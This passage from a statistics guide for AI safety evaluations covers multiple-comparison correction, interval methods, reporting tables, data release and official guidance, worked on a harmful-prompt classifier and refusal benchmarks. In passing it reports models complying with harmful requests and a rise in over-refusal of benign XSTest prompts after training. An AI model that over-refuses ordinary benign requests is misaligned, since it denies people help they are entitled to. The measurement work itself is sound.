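No category shows a significant difference even before correction, so correction doesn't change those results. Over all categories, the Virtuous version complied with 26 of 280 requests and the Subordinate version with 43 of 280 (p = 0.029). A third version, whose principles consist of a single sentence about virtue, also differed from the Subordinate version (p = 0.032) but not from the Virtuous one (p = 0.967). If these three tests are corrected together, both differences from the Subordinate version remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, but neither does under Holm.

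The comparison between the Virtuous and Subordinate versions is central to the paper, so it could reasonably be treated as a single planned test, and its p-value of 0.029 would need no correction. The tests also don't account for all the versions having answered the same requests. An exact McNemar test would, but from the totals alone its p-value could be anywhere from less than 0.001 to about 0.054, depending on how much the two versions' failures overlapped. A second set of models, built on the smaller Mistral-7B, gives stronger evidence of a difference, as the Virtuous version complied with 6 of 240 requests and the Subordinate version with 45.

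In that second set, the choice of family determines whether the difference in one category is significant. The Virtuous and Subordinate versions complied with 1 and 10 of 52 cybercrime requests, with a published p-value of 0.011. This is the second-smallest p-value among the six categories for this pair of models, and it is significant under Benjamini–Hochberg because it is below its threshold of 0.017. Del Pinal and colleagues also compared both versions with a "Generic" one, which makes 18 category tests. If all 18 are corrected together, the threshold is 0.008 and the cybercrime difference is no longer significant.

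## Writing up the results

A results section should show what the evaluator counted, how they calculated each interval and how many tests they ran to reach each finding. Classifier A's results fit into two tables and one paragraph.

### The report

**Results for Classifier A and the chat system**

| Measure | Count | Estimate | 95% interval | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 108 of 120 harmful prompts | 90.0% | 83.3–94.2% | Wilson |
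| Recall, fraud (highest of six categories) | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.9–100% | Wilson |
| Recall, chemical weapons (lowest of six) | 15 of 20 | 75.0% | 53.1–88.8% | Wilson |
| False-positive rate | 9 of 180 benign prompts | 5.0% | 2.7–9.2% | Wilson |
| Precision when 40% of prompts are harmful | 108 of 117 flagged prompts | 92.3% | 86.4–95.8% | Logit |
| Judged harm rate of the chat system | 36 of 300 responses | 12.0% | 8.8–16.2% | Wilson |

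**Recall of Classifier A compared with ten rivals on the same 120 harmful prompts**

| Rival | Only A flags | Only rival flags | A's lead (points) | 95% Bonett–Price interval | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 13 | 1 | 10.0 | 3.7 to 16.0 | 0.0018 | 0.018 |
| E | 11 | 1 | 8.3 | 2.4 to 14.0 | 0.0063 | 0.032 |
| F | 16 | 4 | 10.0 | 2.5 to 17.2 | 0.012 | 0.039 |
| G | 17 | 5 | 10.0 | 2.2 to 17.5 | 0.017 | 0.042 |
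| B | 14 | 4 | 8.3 | 1.2 to 15.2 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| H | 15 | 5 | 8.3 | 0.8 to 15.6 | 0.041 | 0.069 |
| J | 9 | 3 | 5.0 | −1.0 to 10.9 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| K | 10 | 5 | 4.2 | −2.5 to 10.7 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 1.7 | −3.9 to 7.2 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| L | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | −4.5 to 6.1 | 1 | 1 |

The intervals for B and H exclude zero, although their adjusted p-values are above 0.05. Each interval is calculated for one comparison alone, while the adjusted p-values account for all ten. The table should have a note explaining this difference.

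The methods paragraph could read:

> We ran Classifier A and ten rivals once on 120 harmful and 180 benign prompts, at default thresholds. Experts disagreed about 12 prompts, and we kept the published labels for these. An automated judge labelled one chat-system response per prompt. We report 95% Wilson intervals for rates and a logit interval for precision. We tested whether A's recall exceeds 85% with a one-sided exact binomial test, without correction. We compared A's recall with each rival's using exact two-sided McNemar tests, and report 95% Bonett–Price intervals for the differences. We corrected these ten p-values together with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 5% false discovery rate. Control at that rate is approximate because the tests share prompts. We ran no other tests, excluded no prompts and fixed this plan before running any classifier. All intervals treat prompts as independent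 draws.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which tests how answers to the same prompts vary with modality and search, is a published example of this explicit reporting. It lists the models and effects in its Benjamini–Hochberg family, names the analyses left out as exploratory, such as separate fits for two benchmarks, and gives their raw p-values. Its description would be better still with the number of p-values in the family, which a reader needs to redo the correction.

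### Figures that need extra assumptions

Other figures from the example belong in a separate table, with the assumption beside each one.

| Scenario | Added assumption | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful prompts are variants of 30 seed requests | The seeds are independent draws | Recall 90.0% | 79–96% (adjusted Wilson) |
| Correction for the judge's errors | The judge errs as often on these responses as on the 140 calibration items | Harm rate 6.4% | 0–14.0% (adjusted Rogan–Gladen) |
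| Traffic in which 1% of prompts are harmful | Recall and the false-positive rate are the same as on the benchmark | Precision 15.4% | 8.8–25.6% (logit) |

If the prompts come from 30 seeds, the clustered interval should replace the one in the main table, and the McNemar tests should also account for clustering. Clustering is presented here as a separate scenario only because the main example assumes unrelated prompts.

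The evaluator should report the judge-corrected rate separately, even if they prefer it, and, as Fiedler recommends, print Youden's J with it. Here J is 0.78, with an approximate interval of 0.66 to 0.90.

### Wording the claims

| Result | Claims too much | The data support |
|---|---|---|
| High recall | "Classifier A catches 90% of harmful prompts." | "Classifier A flagged 108 of 120 harmful prompts (90.0%, interval 83.3–94.2%). This does not establish recall above 85% (p = 0.075)." |
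| Zero count | "Classifier A does not miss fraud." | "Classifier A missed none of 20 fraud prompts. The 95% upper bound on its miss rate for similar prompts is 13.9%." |
| Non-significant difference | "Classifier C performs as well as A." | "C flagged two fewer harmful prompts than A. Its true recall could be 7 points lower or 4 points higher." |
| Finding that fails correction | "Classifier A outperforms B (p = 0.031)." | "A flagged ten more harmful prompts than B. After correction for ten comparisons, the difference is not significant (adjusted p = 0.062)." |

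The bound of 13.9% holds if the evaluator chose to report on fraud before seeing the results. If the evaluator chose fraud because it had the best result of six categories, they should divide the 5% error allowance by six, which raises the bound to 21.3%.

For the last row, writing "A is no better than B" would be a worse error than the original claim, because the data favour A and are compatible with a lead of 15 points. If the comparison with B was the planned one, the evaluator should report the uncorrected p-value and say where readers can find the plan.

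### What to release

The tables above aren't enough to compare B with D, regroup the prompts or change a disputed label, so readers also need a file with one row per prompt.

| Columns | What a reader can recompute |
|---|---|
| Prompt identifier, expert label, every classifier's verdict | Recall, false-positive rate, precision and any paired comparison |
| Seed and template identifiers | Clustered intervals |
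| Harm category | Recall in each category |
| Each annotator's label | Results under other treatments of contested prompts |
| Whether the evaluator excluded the prompt, and why | Results with the excluded prompts restored |
| Classifier scores and thresholds | Recall at a fixed false-positive rate |
| Judge's label, human label if any, run number | Judge-corrected harm rates and variation between runs |

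A second file should list every test the evaluator ran, including those the paper doesn't discuss, and give each test's raw p-value, the family of tests it belongs to and whether it was planned.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for a shared format for such files, so that researchers can combine results from different evaluations. They could also compare several classifiers' verdicts to find prompts that nearly every classifier gets wrong, which may be mislabelled.

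Safety evaluators may have good reasons not to publish their prompts, since some contain dangerous details and developers could train on them. Readers can still check the statistics in this example using only stable identifiers and verdicts. Checking whether the labels are right requires the text, so an evaluator who withholds it could let an outside reviewer read a sample.

### What official guidance asks for

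Government guidance asks evaluators to report uncertainty but mostly lets them choose the formula. *Best Practice* (2026) is advice to third-party evaluators published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It accepts standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, so an evaluator could follow it and still report a zero-width Wald interval for a score of 20/20.

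In the United States, NIST opened a draft called AI 800-2 to public comment in January 2026, through *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three sections covers analysing and reporting results. Arawjo complains that such guidelines often don't recommend methods.

NIST has been more specific about what an interval should describe. Its February 2026 *New Report* summarises a companion document, AI 800-3, which separates benchmark accuracy (performance on these questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). The two need different intervals. If Classifier A always gives a prompt the same label, its recall on this benchmark is exactly 90%, with no sampling error. The Wilson interval describes its recall on the wider population of harmful prompts.

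The chat system's judged harm rate has both kinds of uncertainty. With five runs of each prompt and the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, its standard error would be 0.6 points for these 300 prompts and 1.5 points for the wider population of prompts. A difference between two systems can therefore be statistically significant for the benchmark prompts but not for the wider population. NIST states that no single formula suits every evaluation and asks evaluators to disclose their assumptions. It also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system. These models can give narrower intervals but require more assumptions.

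The Network recommends checking automated judges against human labels on a representative sample. It mentions prediction-powered inference but doesn't say how many labels to collect. The guide doesn't cover red-team tests, including automated refusal tests, or the interpretation of results, so many measurements of harm rates fall outside its scope. Its advice on records still applies to them. It recommends keeping full logs, including the judge's, and recording the model version, provider, settings and code version.

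One of its rules of thumb, to use 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, doesn't suit small safety benchmarks. With 120 harmful prompts, that leaves 24 to 36 for measuring recall, and a score of 27/30 has a Wilson interval of 74–97%. The Network adds in a footnote that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than the percentage. For a benchmark of this size, the evaluator should tune on prompts from elsewhere if possible.

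The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, sets the broader goal of giving others enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the post as a case for maximum transparency. What evaluators should keep private is less settled, and UK AISI listed it among the field's open questions in February 2026.

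NIST's *Reporting Uncertainty*, an older policy written for physical measurements, is more demanding. It calls for a list of every component of uncertainty, marked according to whether the researcher estimated it by statistical methods or by other means. For Classifier A's recall, the list would include sampling error, estimated statistically, and the contested labels, which could move recall between 87.6% and 93.3% and would be marked as estimated by other means.

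### Software

Standard packages for Python and R compute most of these quantities, but their defaults often differ from the methods recommended here. This table lists the defaults in releases up to 2025.

| Quantity | Python | R | Default to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson interval | `proportion_confint(108, 120, method="wilson")` in statsmodels | `prop.test(108, 120, correct=FALSE)` | statsmodels gives the Wald interval; R adds a continuity correction, which widens the interval |
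| Exact binomial test | `binomtest(108, 120, 0.85, alternative="greater")` in SciPy | `binom.test(108, 120, 0.85, alternative="greater")` | Both run a two-sided test against 0.5 |
| Exact McNemar test | `mcnemar(table, exact=True)` in statsmodels | `binom.test(14, 18)` | statsmodels is exact; R's `mcnemar.test` uses the chi-squared approximation |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | `false_discovery_control(p)` in SciPy | `p.adjust(p, method="BH")` | R's `p.adjust` uses Holm; `multipletests` in statsmodels uses Holm–Šidák, a close relative |

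The binomial functions also return Clopper–Pearson intervals (in SciPy, through `proportion_ci()`). With the one-sided option, the interval is one-sided too, so for 108/120 it runs from 84.3% to 100%.

Because defaults can change, an evaluator should set every option by name and test the function on a case with a known answer. A score of 19/20 is a good test for interval functions because the Wilson and Wald lower limits are far apart, at 76.4% and 85.4%.

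The Bonett–Price interval takes one line in a spreadsheet. Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, calculates it automatically, along with Wilson intervals and judge corrections. Its output would not match the comparison table above because it uses mid-p-values for McNemar tests, compares every pair of systems (55 comparisons for 11 classifiers instead of 10), and controls the family-wise error rate instead of the false discovery rate. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

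### Checking a published table

Readers can learn a good deal from a table that gives only percentages and the number of items, n.

Multiplying a reported percentage by n recovers the count, which should be a whole number, within rounding. A recall of 91.0% on 120 prompts is impossible, because 109 flags give 90.8% and 110 give 91.7%. Either the denominator is different or the paper contains an error. Ma and colleagues trained chat models to resist attacks over several turns. All 22 XSTest refusal rates in their main table are multiples of 0.4%. That fits XSTest's 250 benign prompts, so each rate converts into an exact count.

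A confidence interval for recall should be based on the number of harmful prompts. If a paper reports a recall of 90% on "300 prompts" but only 120 of them are harmful, using n = 300 gives a Wilson interval of 86.1–92.9%, which is too narrow. If the prompts are variants of a smaller number of requests, dividing n by the number of variants per request gives a cautious interval.

**Calculating the missing intervals.** The untrained Llama model in the same table refused 25 of the 250 benign prompts (10.0%, Wilson interval 6.9–14.3%). After training with the self-checking reward that Ma and colleagues propose, it refused 51 (20.4%, interval 15.9–25.8%). The intervals don't overlap, so the increase in refusals is probably real.

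**The range of possible paired p-values can be worked out from the totals alone.** With 25 and 51 refusals, the exact McNemar p-value is about 0.004 even in the least favourable case, where the two versions refused entirely different prompts. The evidence is weaker for the Qwen model, which refused 18 prompts originally and 25 with the external-reward version's instructions but no training. That p-value could be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.36, depending on the overlap.

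The table compares 11 versions of each model and marks the best value in every column in bold. With this many comparisons, the best value may not remain significant after correction. The Llama model's increase in refusals does, because its p-value of 0.004 is below 0.005, the Bonferroni threshold for comparing ten versions with the original.

In some charts, the error bars extend one standard error on either side of the estimate. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that this makes the uncertainty look about half as large as a 95% interval would. For Classifier A's recall, the bars would extend 2.7 points each way instead of about 5.4. If the caption doesn't say what the bars show, a reader can calculate the standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), and compare it with how far the bars extend on each side.
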